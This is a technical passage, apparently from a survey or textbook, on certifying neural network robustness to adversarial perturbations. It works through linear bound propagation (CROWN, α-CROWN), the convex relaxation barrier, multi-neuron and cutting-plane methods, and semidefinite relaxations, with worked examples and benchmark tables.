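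For h1 + h2 + 0.5, the bound is 0.5 − 2α and its derivative is −2. If α starts at CROWN's slope of 1 and the step size is 0.1, each step lowers α by 0.2. After four steps the bound has risen from −1.5 to 0.1, which is enough for a proof, and the fifth step reaches the true minimum of 0.5.

In practice, α-CROWN's bounds can be tighter than a linear program's, even though gradient ascent may not find the best slopes in a deep network. A linear program takes l and u as fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later ones, so optimising the slopes can improve l and u and the lines that depend on them. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program's bound is much tighter than the backward pass's initial bound, but gradient ascent soon produces a tighter one. A new linear program built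 from the improved l and u then gives only a slightly tighter bound. They report that the optimisation can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

This advantage holds only against programs that take l and u from a method requiring less computation. Solving two linear programs for every neuron, as Salman and colleagues did on their cluster, gives bounds at least as tight as any choice of slopes, but takes far more computation.

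### Sigmoids, softmax and attention

The backward pass needs only a line above and a line below each activation function between l and u, so it also works for activations other than ReLU. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), bends upward for negative z and downward for positive z. If l and u are both positive, the straight line between the ends of the curve lies below it, and any tangent lies above it. If both are negative, the straight line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.

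When the range includes zero, Zhang and colleagues' CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the curve to touch it on the positive side, using binary search to find the point of contact. It draws the lower line from the right end in the same way. DeepPoly avoids the search by giving both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u. This is simpler but can be much looser. For a range from −2 to 2, DeepPoly's lines are 0.34 apart, compared with 0.055 for CROWN's. In CROWN's experiments, sigmoid, tanh and arctan networks took 16% to 40% longer to certify than ReLU networks of the same size.

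Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to bound. Their attention layers compute scores by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. They turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, and then multiply the weights by further input-dependent numbers. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are simple, because both curves bend upward throughout. A product xy needs a plane instead of a line. If x is at least lx and y is at least ly, then (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

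xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

Similar inequalities give planes above the product. These planes can be far from the true surface. When x and y both range from −1 to 1, their product at x = y = 0 is 0, but the planes only bound it between −1 and 1, which is no tighter than interval arithmetic.

### Bounding any computation graph

Early implementations of linear bounds each covered one kind of network, and researchers had to derive the formulas again for every new design. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that automates this derivation. It treats a network as a graph of basic operations, such as additions, matrix products and activation functions. Each type of operation has one rule, which takes linear coefficients on the operation's output and returns coefficients on its inputs plus a constant.

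The library starts at the output and applies these rules backward, much as backpropagation does for gradients. If several later operations use the same value, the library adds the coefficients from all of them before going further back. In the skip-connection example above, x1 gets a coefficient of 2α through the ReLUs and −1 through the direct connection. These sum to 2α − 1, which is zero at α = 1/2. Bounding the two paths separately at that slope would lose this cancellation and give a lower bound of −1.5 instead of 0.5.

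The method also works with other sets of allowed inputs, since only the final minimisation depends on the set's exact shape. For text, Xu and colleagues let an attacker replace up to a fixed number of words with synonyms. The linear bound is a sum of one term per word, so dynamic programming (building the answer up one word at a time) finds the worst combination without trying every one. Singh and colleagues had already used DeepPoly to certify images against rotation. They split the range of angles into small pieces, computed an interval for every pixel over each piece, and certified each resulting box.

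The first Transformer results were modest. Xu and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier, trained in the ordinary way, that classified 82.0% of test sentences correctly. Linear bounds gave a certified accuracy of 65.0% against one synonym substitution and 38.7% against up to six, while interval bounds gave 0.6% in both cases. On an LSTM, an older type of language network, the same linear method certified no sentences.

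### Speed and tightness

Most direct comparisons with linear-program solvers date from 2018, and both hardware and software have improved a great deal since then. The ratios are still informative. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* tested Fast-Lin on 100 images of handwritten digits, using one processor core and one randomly chosen rival class per image. These are the average ℓ∞ results for networks with 1,024 neurons per layer:

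| Layers | Fast-Lin radius | Linear-program radius | Distance of adversarial examples found | Fast-Lin time | Linear-program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.129 | 0.16 s | 20.8 s |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.148 | 1.1 s | 52.7 s |
| 4 | 0.008 | infeasible | 0.130 | 2.3 s | infeasible |

Fast-Lin's radii were about 9% smaller than the solver's, and it was 47 to 133 times faster. In the ℓ2 norm, its radii were 12% to 16% smaller. Depth weakened its certificates much more than the lack of a solver did. The attacks found adversarial examples at about four times the certified radius in two-layer networks, but at about 16 times in four-layer networks.

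Adaptive slopes recovered part of this loss. On larger networks with four and seven layers, Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN's radii were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, which is unsurprising because it needs separate matrices for the upper and lower bounds. Such methods can also handle bigger networks. Singh and colleagues reported that DeepZ certified 97% of the cases tested on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average.

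Linear bound propagation is still used in 2026, now mostly on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, a current verifier, runs α-CROWN first and uses branch and bound only if the result is undecided, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes. Each bound takes so little computation that the verifier can process tens of thousands of cases at once on one graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

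A better solver or better slopes cannot raise the bound above the optimum of the triangle relaxation. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* tested Fast-Lin on a digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, small enough to compute the critical radius exactly. The average certified radius was 0.0309 with Fast-Lin and 0.0319 with a linear program for every neuron, but the average critical radius was 0.0777. Nearly all of Fast-Lin's shortfall on this network therefore came from the triangle relaxation.

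## The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues showed that the shortfall on the 40-neuron network reflects a general limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that a family of fast verifiers cannot do better than the triangle relaxation, then used their computing cluster to measure the resulting shortfall on larger networks.

### One framework for the fast methods

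Their framework starts from the exact problem, which is to minimise the margin subject to z = Wh + b for every affine layer and h = σ(z) for every neuron, where σ is the activation function. A relaxation keeps the first equation and replaces the second with

σ_low(z) ≤ h ≤ σ_up(z).

Between l and u, σ_low is a convex function that never exceeds σ, and σ_up is a concave (downward-bending) function that never falls below σ. The allowed pairs (z, h) therefore form a convex set that contains every pair the neuron can produce.

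Most of the methods in the previous section correspond to particular choices of these two functions. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly use one straight line on each side. Interval propagation is a backward pass that stops after a single layer. The tightest choice is the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it, which for a ReLU gives the triangle. Any other choice allows a larger set of values, so its minimum margin cannot be higher.

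### Why the dual gives the same bound

Another way to get a bound is to take the dual of the exact problem, keeping the real ReLUs, as Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2018. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from this dual equals the bound from the tightest layer-wise relaxation, so the method has the same relaxation error even though it never explicitly relaxes the ReLUs.

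The small network shows why. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, we can add (z1 + z2)/2 to the margin and subtract x1 without changing it:

margin = 2.5 + (z1/2 − ReLU(z1)) + (z2/2 − ReLU(z2)) − x1.

The dual method minimises each part separately. At ε = 1, z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, and each bracket has a minimum of −1, at both ends of that range. The last term is at least −1. The bound is therefore 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, the same as the triangle program's, although the true minimum is 0.5. The bound is loose because the method chooses z1, z2 and x1 independently, when in the network x1 and x2 determine both pre-activations.

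In general, the dual attaches a multiplier to each equation, as the 1/2 does here, and looks for the multipliers that give the highest bound. Once they are fixed, nothing links the neurons any more, and each one leaves a small problem of its own:

minimise μz − λh, where h = ReLU(z) and l ≤ z ≤ u.

This expression is linear in the pair (z, h), and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it. For the graph of a ReLU, that convex set is the triangle. Replacing the ReLUs with triangles therefore leaves all these minima unchanged, whatever the multipliers. The same argument applies to sigmoid and tanh, and to max pooling (a layer that outputs the largest value in each group of inputs) when the groups do not overlap.

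A second theorem shows that the tightest relaxation and its dual have the same optimal value for these functions too, as they do for the triangle program. A method in the framework can therefore lose precision by using looser functions than the triangle or suboptimal multipliers, but it cannot be more precise than the tightest relaxation.

### What the ceiling assumes

The theorems take the pre-activation bounds l and u as given, so α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program whose l and u came from a quicker method. No method in the framework can improve on the bound from a triangle program whose l and u also come from triangle programs, because these programs give the narrowest ranges, and the triangle for a narrower range lies inside the triangle for a wider one.

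The limit also assumes that l and u hold over the whole perturbation ball. Ehlers' repeated programs can exceed it because their bounds only have to hold for counterexamples.

Salman and colleagues stress that "optimal" here refers to each nonlinear layer taken separately. The smallest convex set containing all the values the whole network can produce would be tighter, and the minimum margin over it would be exact. But Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, point out that computing this set is no easier than solving the original problem.

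### How much the barrier costs

To measure the gap, Salman and colleagues compared four methods on networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The first was projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the input in small steps along the gradient and moves it back whenever it leaves the perturbation ball. The second was an exact solver based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), with a time limit of one hour. MILP extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers, so a variable of 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is off or on. The third was the best linear program, with every l and u computed by the triangle program. The fourth was Wong and Kolter's backward pass, listed below as the greedy bound.

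These are robust errors for MLP-B, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images whose perturbation ball contains a point that the network misclassifies, so an attack gives a lower bound and a verifier an upper bound. "Adversarial" training uses examples that PGD finds, and "certifiable" training minimises a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound.

| Training | ε | Error without perturbation | PGD attack | MILP, lower and upper | Best linear program | Greedy bound |
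|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certifiable | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certifiable | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

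For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, the attack and the greedy bound are 55 percentage points apart. Solving the linear programs to optimality closes less than 10 points of that gap. Weak attacks cannot explain all of the remaining gap, because the exact solver certified 65.63% of the images and the best linear program only 38.41%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore provably robust, but no method in the framework can certify them. The true share may be higher, because the solver ran out of time on another 18%.

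On the certifiably trained network at the same ε, by contrast, the exact solver finished on every image and found a robust error of 14.45%. The best linear program's bound was less than 3 percentage points too high, and the greedy bound was less than 4 too high. The network's robust error is also lower than that of the adversarially trained network, which is somewhere between 16.25% and 34.37%. At ε = 0.3 the linear program is nearly exact, but the network misclassifies 39% of the images even without a perturbation, so there is little robustness left to certify.

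### The gap measured as a radius

Salman and colleagues also used bisection to find each method's certified radius, and the smallest distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, for networks with normal or adversarial training, the attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. For certifiably trained networks it was mostly below 1.5 times. The table gives the averages for a small convolutional network, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs:

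| Images | Training | Greedy radius | Best linear-program radius | PGD distance | PGD ÷ linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | Certifiable | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 1.4 |
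| CIFAR-10 | Certifiable | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

On CIFAR-10, certifiable training gave much larger radii, but the attack's distance was still twice the certified radius, compared with 2.4 times for normal training and 1.4 times for adversarial training. One possible reason is that training used ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and did nothing to tighten the bounds at the much larger radii in the last row.

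These figures come from only ten images per dataset. The search for the linear-program radius also stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius, so small differences between those two columns mean little. The PGD distance is an upper bound on the critical radius, so the ratios may overstate the verifier's error.

A later experiment by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues supports the same conclusion with far more images. They used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassified. On a normally trained MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, 842 images withstood the attack at ε = 0.026. DeepPoly certified 160 of them and the best triangle program 201. The researchers' own relaxation, which the triangle barrier does not limit, certified 429, so at least 228 of the images that the triangle program failed to certify are robust. On a convolutional network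 trained to be certifiable, the triangle program certified 743 of the 831 images that withstood the attack, even at the much larger ε of 0.3.

### A function that no network makes exact

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different bounds, so a better choice of weights might eliminate the error. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues examined when this is possible. They call an analysis precise if it gives exact lower and upper bounds on the network's output for every box of inputs.

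Baader and colleagues prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network on which the triangle relaxation is precise. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When x is between −1 and 1, the upper sides of the two triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. Interval bounds give a maximum of 2, and an earlier result that the paper cites shows that no ReLU network for |x| has precise interval bounds.

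With two inputs, this fails even for the maximum. One network for it is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

At x = y = 1 this bound is 3/2, but the maximum of two numbers no greater than 1 cannot exceed 1. A more symmetric network, (x + y)/2 + ReLU(x − y)/2 + ReLU(y − x)/2, also gives 3/2.

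Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum escapes this. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a point with a small square around it in which every ReLU either stays on, stays off, or switches exactly on that line.
2. Inside the square, all the switching ReLUs depend on x − y alone. A sum of such ReLUs can be replaced by a linear term plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y), and so can a ReLU applied to such a sum. Neither replacement loosens the triangle bounds. Repeating this removes one layer after another, until a single ReLU remains.
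3. The only network of that form that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its triangle bound is too high.

The result is surprising because the maximum is easy to bound in other ways. The maximum never decreases when either input grows, so running the network once at the top corner of the box gives its exact upper bound. A verifier can also treat the maximum as one operation with its own tightest relaxation, as Salman's framework does for max pooling. The failure comes from building the maximum out of ReLUs and relaxing each one separately.

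The theorem rules out exact bounds, but the unavoidable error can be small. For y + ReLU(x − y) on a square of side s whose diagonal is the line x = y, the upper bound is too high by s/2, so the error shrinks as the square gets smaller. Baader and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even its interval bounds are within that tolerance on every box. Such a network may be very large, and training may not find it. Still, the theorem alone cannot explain why certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones.

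### Choosing the network to suit the relaxation

The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network. But a developer who can choose the network can look for one on which the relaxation is nearly exact, and Salman and colleagues conclude that the barrier need not be a problem for certified training.

In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured how training affects the tightness of interval bounds. Tightness is the width of the smallest box containing the network's outputs divided by the width of the interval bounds, so a value of 1 means the intervals are exact. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD at ε = 8/255, tightness was 0.007, meaning the intervals were about 140 times too wide. With interval-bound training at the same ε, it was 0.977.

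They computed these values for extremely small boxes, in which no ReLU is unstable. To check that the measure still works at realistic box sizes, they compared it with an exact solver on a small MNIST network. The average error was at most 0.5% for ε up to the value used in training, and 2.2% at twice that value. The triangle relaxation is never looser than intervals, so it is also nearly exact wherever intervals are.

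Interval training lowered accuracy on unperturbed test images from the 69.3% achieved with PGD training to 42.2%. Part of that loss may be unnecessary, because a network can be certifiable without being so tight. At ε = 2/255, a training method that propagates smaller boxes gave a tightness of 0.182, compared with 0.803 for interval training. Its certified accuracy was still higher, at 57.7% against 51.3%. Both certified accuracies came from a stronger verifier that can go beyond the triangle relaxation.

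For a network already trained in the ordinary way, the remaining option is to improve the verifier, for instance by relaxing several neurons together. This takes more computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) adds joint bounds only for a few neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. But Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer is inexact on some networks, unless the verifier also rewrites the network or splits the input region.

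## Tighter relaxations: groups of neurons, cutting planes and semidefinite programs

On the small network at ε = 1, the triangle program's worst case is h1 = h2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0). Each value lies inside its neuron's triangle, so no sound inequality in z1 and h1 alone, or in z2 and h2 alone, can rule out this point. Ruling it out requires an inequality that involves more of the network's variables, and there are several ways to find one.

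### Joint constraints on groups of neurons

Every input in the ball satisfies

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + ε.

The possible pairs (z1, z2) form the diamond with corners (±2ε, 0) and (0, ±2ε). Over this diamond the left side bends upward and the right side is linear, so it is enough to compare them at the corners. Both sides equal 2ε at (2ε, 0) and (0, 2ε), and both equal 0 at the other two corners. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, the inequality gives

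h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + ε ≤ 2ε,

which is the true maximum. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1 that is 0.5, so the input is certified, and the certified radius now equals the critical radius of 1.25. The two triangles gave the same inequality with 2ε in place of ε.

The new inequality is one side of the joint hull, the smallest convex set that contains every combination (z1, z2, h1, h2) the network can produce. To find it, a verifier has to use the diamond. If it used only the separate bounds of −2ε and 2ε on z1 and z2, it would have to include the corner (2ε, 2ε) of the square, and the joint hull would be no tighter than the two separate triangles. The verifier can easily get the extra bounds here because the sum z1 + z2 and the difference z1 − z2 are linear functions of the previous layer, so it can bound them in the same way as a single pre-activation.

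Gagandeep Singh and colleagues generalized this idea in 2019 with a method called k-ReLU. It takes groups of up to k unstable neurons from the same layer. Each neuron in a group is either on or off, which gives up to 2^k cases, and in each case the outputs are linear in the pre-activations. The new constraints describe the convex hull of all the cases together. Both k and the number of groups must be small, because a layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

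*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports that k-ReLU certified 506 images on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, while RefineZono, an earlier verifier that relaxes neurons separately, certified 316. Finding the hulls is the slow part, and *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaced exact hulls with fast approximations. The method also works for activation functions other than ReLU. It certified up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks.

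More joint constraints do not always help a verifier that has to finish within a time limit. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* tested this in Marabou, a verifier that splits a problem into cases when its bounds are too loose. The method picks just two or three neurons from one layer, using a score that estimates how much the looseness of each neuron's relaxation affects the output. It then bounds sums and differences of their relaxation errors, which takes 4 combinations for two neurons and 20 for three. The researchers ran 344 robustness queries with a limit of just under four hours each:

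| Bounds computed before splitting | Queries solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The largest gain came on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of queries solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On easy queries the joint bounds were unnecessary, and plain DeepPoly was faster. On one small network with multiplication and softmax layers, joint bounds for nearly all neurons did best, solving all 36 queries, while the selective version solved 29.

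### Looking past the pre-activation to the inputs

k-ReLU has a blind spot. When a layer has only one unstable neuron there is nothing to group it with, and the method falls back on the triangle. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took a different route, which still relaxes one neuron at a time but relates its output to the separate inputs of its weighted sum. The triangle relates the output only to the sum itself.

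Suppose that h = ReLU(w·x + b) and that each input x_i has its own interval. Call the end of the interval where w_i x_i is smallest the low end, lo_i, and the other one the high end, hi_i. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. Take any set I for which ℓ(I) is at least 0, and any further input k that would make it negative. Then

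h ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − lo_i) + ℓ(I)(x_k − lo_k)/(hi_k − lo_k),

where the sum runs over I. Together with h ≥ 0, h ≥ w·x + b and the input intervals, these inequalities describe the smallest possible convex set when the inputs fill a box.

For the small network, ℓ is 0 when either input is at its low end and the other at its high end, so the last term vanishes and each neuron gets two upper bounds:

h1 ≤ x1 + ε and h1 ≤ x2 + ε,

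h2 ≤ x1 + ε and h2 ≤ ε − x2.

The average of the two bounds on h1 is (x1 + x2)/2 + ε, which is the upper side of its triangle. Adding the second bound on h1 to the second bound on h2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε. This bound is exact, although no single constraint involves both neurons. The same inequalities also tighten the bound on the network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1. They include ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output is at most 1, whereas the triangle allowed 3/2.

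The maximum number of inequalities grows rapidly with the number of inputs. It is 2 for a neuron with two inputs, 1,260 for one with ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ for one with 100. A verifier needs only the inequalities that its current solution violates, and it can find the most violated one quickly. It sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from its low end towards its high end, then adds them to I in that order until the next one would make ℓ negative, and that next input becomes k.

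Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again, three times in all. FastC2V runs a DeepPoly-style backward pass, reconstructs the neuron values that attain the bound, and replaces a neuron's upper line wherever those values violate one of the new inequalities. These are the numbers of images certified out of the first 1,000, with the average time per image where it was measured on the same machine:

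| Method | Digits, 6 × 200 neurons | Digits, 9 × 200 neurons | Digits, small convolutional | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 292 (2.4 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 477 (25 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle program | 344 (218 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| OptC2V | 601 (403 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
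| k-ReLU | 574 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Withstood the attack | 901 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

On six of the seven networks tested, FastC2V certified more images than the full triangle program, and it was faster on all seven. Using a single well-chosen upper line therefore usually certified more images than solving a looser problem optimally. OptC2V and k-ReLU certified similar numbers of images, and both left hundreds undecided on the digit networks. The inequalities assume that a neuron's inputs can vary independently within a box, which is true of the pixels but not of the neurons in a hidden layer.

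### Cutting planes inside bound propagation

Solvers for mixed-integer programs have long used inequalities of this kind, which they call cutting planes or cuts. In the exact program, each unstable neuron's on-off indicator δ (1 or 0) must satisfy

h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, eliminating it gives back the triangle. The triangle program's worst case on the small network corresponds to δ = 0.75 for both neurons, as if each were three-quarters on. A cut is a linear inequality that holds for every solution with whole-number indicators but fails for some fractional ones.

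Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, showed how to use cuts without a linear-program solver. Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any linear inequality in the pre-activations, outputs and indicators of any layers. Each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0. For the cut h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + ε on the small network, this gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + β(h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 − ε).

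The inequality holds because the bracket is never positive. For β between 0 and 1, the coefficients of h1 and h2 are −(1 − β), so the usual backward pass replaces both neurons with their upper lines. The result is

margin ≥ 2.5 − (3 − β)ε.

This is the old bound at β = 0 and is exact at β = 1. Gradient ascent can find the best β together with the slopes α.

GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from an ordinary mixed-integer solver with case-splitting turned off. The solver looks for cuts on the CPU while bound propagation runs on the GPU. Such a solver often cannot verify a large network by itself, but Zhang and colleagues found that it produces useful cuts quickly. Combined with branch and bound, GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the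 2021 verification competition. These results come from the combined system, so they do not show how much the cuts would achieve without branch and bound.

### Semidefinite relaxations

A different family of relaxations keeps track of products of variables. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, began from the fact that h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

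h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0.

The third constraint makes h equal to either 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger of these. An interval for an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, so −ε ≤ x ≤ ε becomes x² ≤ ε². Verification then becomes an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear or quadratic constraints, and this formulation is still exact.

The next step, called lifting, gives every product its own variable. For the small network, let v = (1, x1, x2, h1, h2) and let P be the 5 × 5 matrix vvᵀ, whose entries are the products of all pairs of these numbers. Every original constraint is linear in the entries of P. For example, h1² = h1z1 becomes "the entry for h1² equals the entry for h1x1 plus the entry for h1x2". P must also have the form vvᵀ, which means that it is positive semidefinite (wᵀPw ≥ 0 for every vector w) and has rank one. Only the rank condition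 is not convex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

The relaxation has a geometric meaning. A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. Dropping the rank condition therefore lets each number in v become a vector. The number 1 becomes a unit vector e, the value of a variable is the component of its vector along e, and a product becomes a dot product. The condition h(h − z) = 0 now says that the vector h is perpendicular to h − z, which puts h on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to z. The largest component of h along e is therefore half the component of z plus half its length:

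h·e ≤ (z·e + ‖z‖)/2.

On the small network, adding this for both neurons gives

h1·e + h2·e ≤ x1·e + (‖x1 + x2‖ + ‖x1 − x2‖)/2.

The two vectors x1 and x2 each have length at most ε. By the parallelogram law, the squares of ‖x1 + x2‖ and ‖x1 − x2‖ add up to at most 4ε², so the lengths add up to at most 2√2·ε. The bound on h1 + h2 is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, and the relaxation attains it when x1 = εe and x2 is perpendicular to e with length ε.

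| Relaxation | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | 0.625 |
| Triangle program | 3ε | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.41ε | 1.036 |
| Joint hull, or Tjandraatmadja's inequalities | 2ε | 1.25 |

The semidefinite program certifies the input at ε = 1, with a margin of at least 0.086. Its bound is tighter than the triangles' bound because x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 cannot both have length 2ε, and the products in P encode this constraint. It has no advantage for a single ReLU, since the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph over its input interval.

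Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for networks with random weights, the gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds grows with the square root of the dimension. In their experiments, the semidefinite program gave useful certificates for networks that had not been trained to suit it. For one of these, an adversarially trained digit classifier, the certificates were useful at ε = 0.1, whereas earlier relaxations had managed only smaller perturbations such as 0.05.

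The drawback is the size of P. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons gives a matrix with 1,285 rows and about 1.65 million entries. The triangle program for the same network has fewer than 2,000 variables. With the standard solvers, called interior-point methods, the time per step grows with the cube of the number of rows, so doubling the rows multiplies that time by about eight. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks with more than about 10,000 neurons are still too large for this method, even with better solvers and hardware. It adds that semidefinite programs also take too much computation to use for the pre-activation bounds. In deep networks those bounds then come from a looser method, which weakens the final result.

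### Keeping only some of the products

A matrix can be positive semidefinite only if each of its 2 × 2 blocks on the diagonal is too. For a pair of variables x and h, this weaker condition requires the square of the entry for xh to be at most the product of the entries for x² and h². This is a second-order cone constraint, which solvers handle much faster than a full semidefinite constraint.

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, add such constraints to the triangle program for a few selected products. They rank unstable neurons by the width of the pre-activation interval times the neuron's influence on the margin, and keep at most 32 products per hidden layer. They also bound each product by planes, like those that linear bound propagation uses for attention layers. On a digit network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons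 at ε = 0.1, they report:

| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 12.31% | – |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| All three in sequence | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| All three, with a faster semidefinite stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |

A PGD attack failed on 90% of the images, so no verifier could have certified more than that. The semidefinite program came within 4 percentage points of this limit, but it took about five and a half hours per image. For each rival class, the sequence of methods tries the linear relaxation first and moves on to the slower methods only if that fails. Training had used a semidefinite bound as a penalty, which probably makes the semidefinite verifier look better than it would on other networks.

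On convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, the cone method's certified accuracy was mostly equal to α,β-CROWN's or up to about 3 percentage points higher. The tests used 200 or 300 images, so one percentage point is two or three images. α,β-CROWN had a limit of 120 seconds per property and a graphics card with only 12 GB of memory. Average times per image were similar on digits, at 43 and 40 seconds, but the cone method was slower on CIFAR-10, at 305 seconds compared with 120. The comparison shows that a fixed relaxation can perform about as well as splitting on small networks of this kind, but not that it is better.

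### Adding the signs of the products

Other researchers have tightened the semidefinite program further. The original program leaves out the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Both h and h − z are non-negative for every ReLU, so all products of such quantities should be non-negative too. In the program's worst case for the small network at ε = 1, h1 − z1 and h2 − z2 both equal 0.21, but the entry for their product is −0.21. Requiring that entry to be non-negative rules out this solution, so the bound must fall below 2.41.

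A matrix is doubly non-negative if it is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. It is completely positive, which is a stricter condition, if it equals BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) proves that the completely positive version of the problem is exact. This version is convex but no easier than the original, because even checking whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly non-negative relaxation is the simplest tractable approximation to it.

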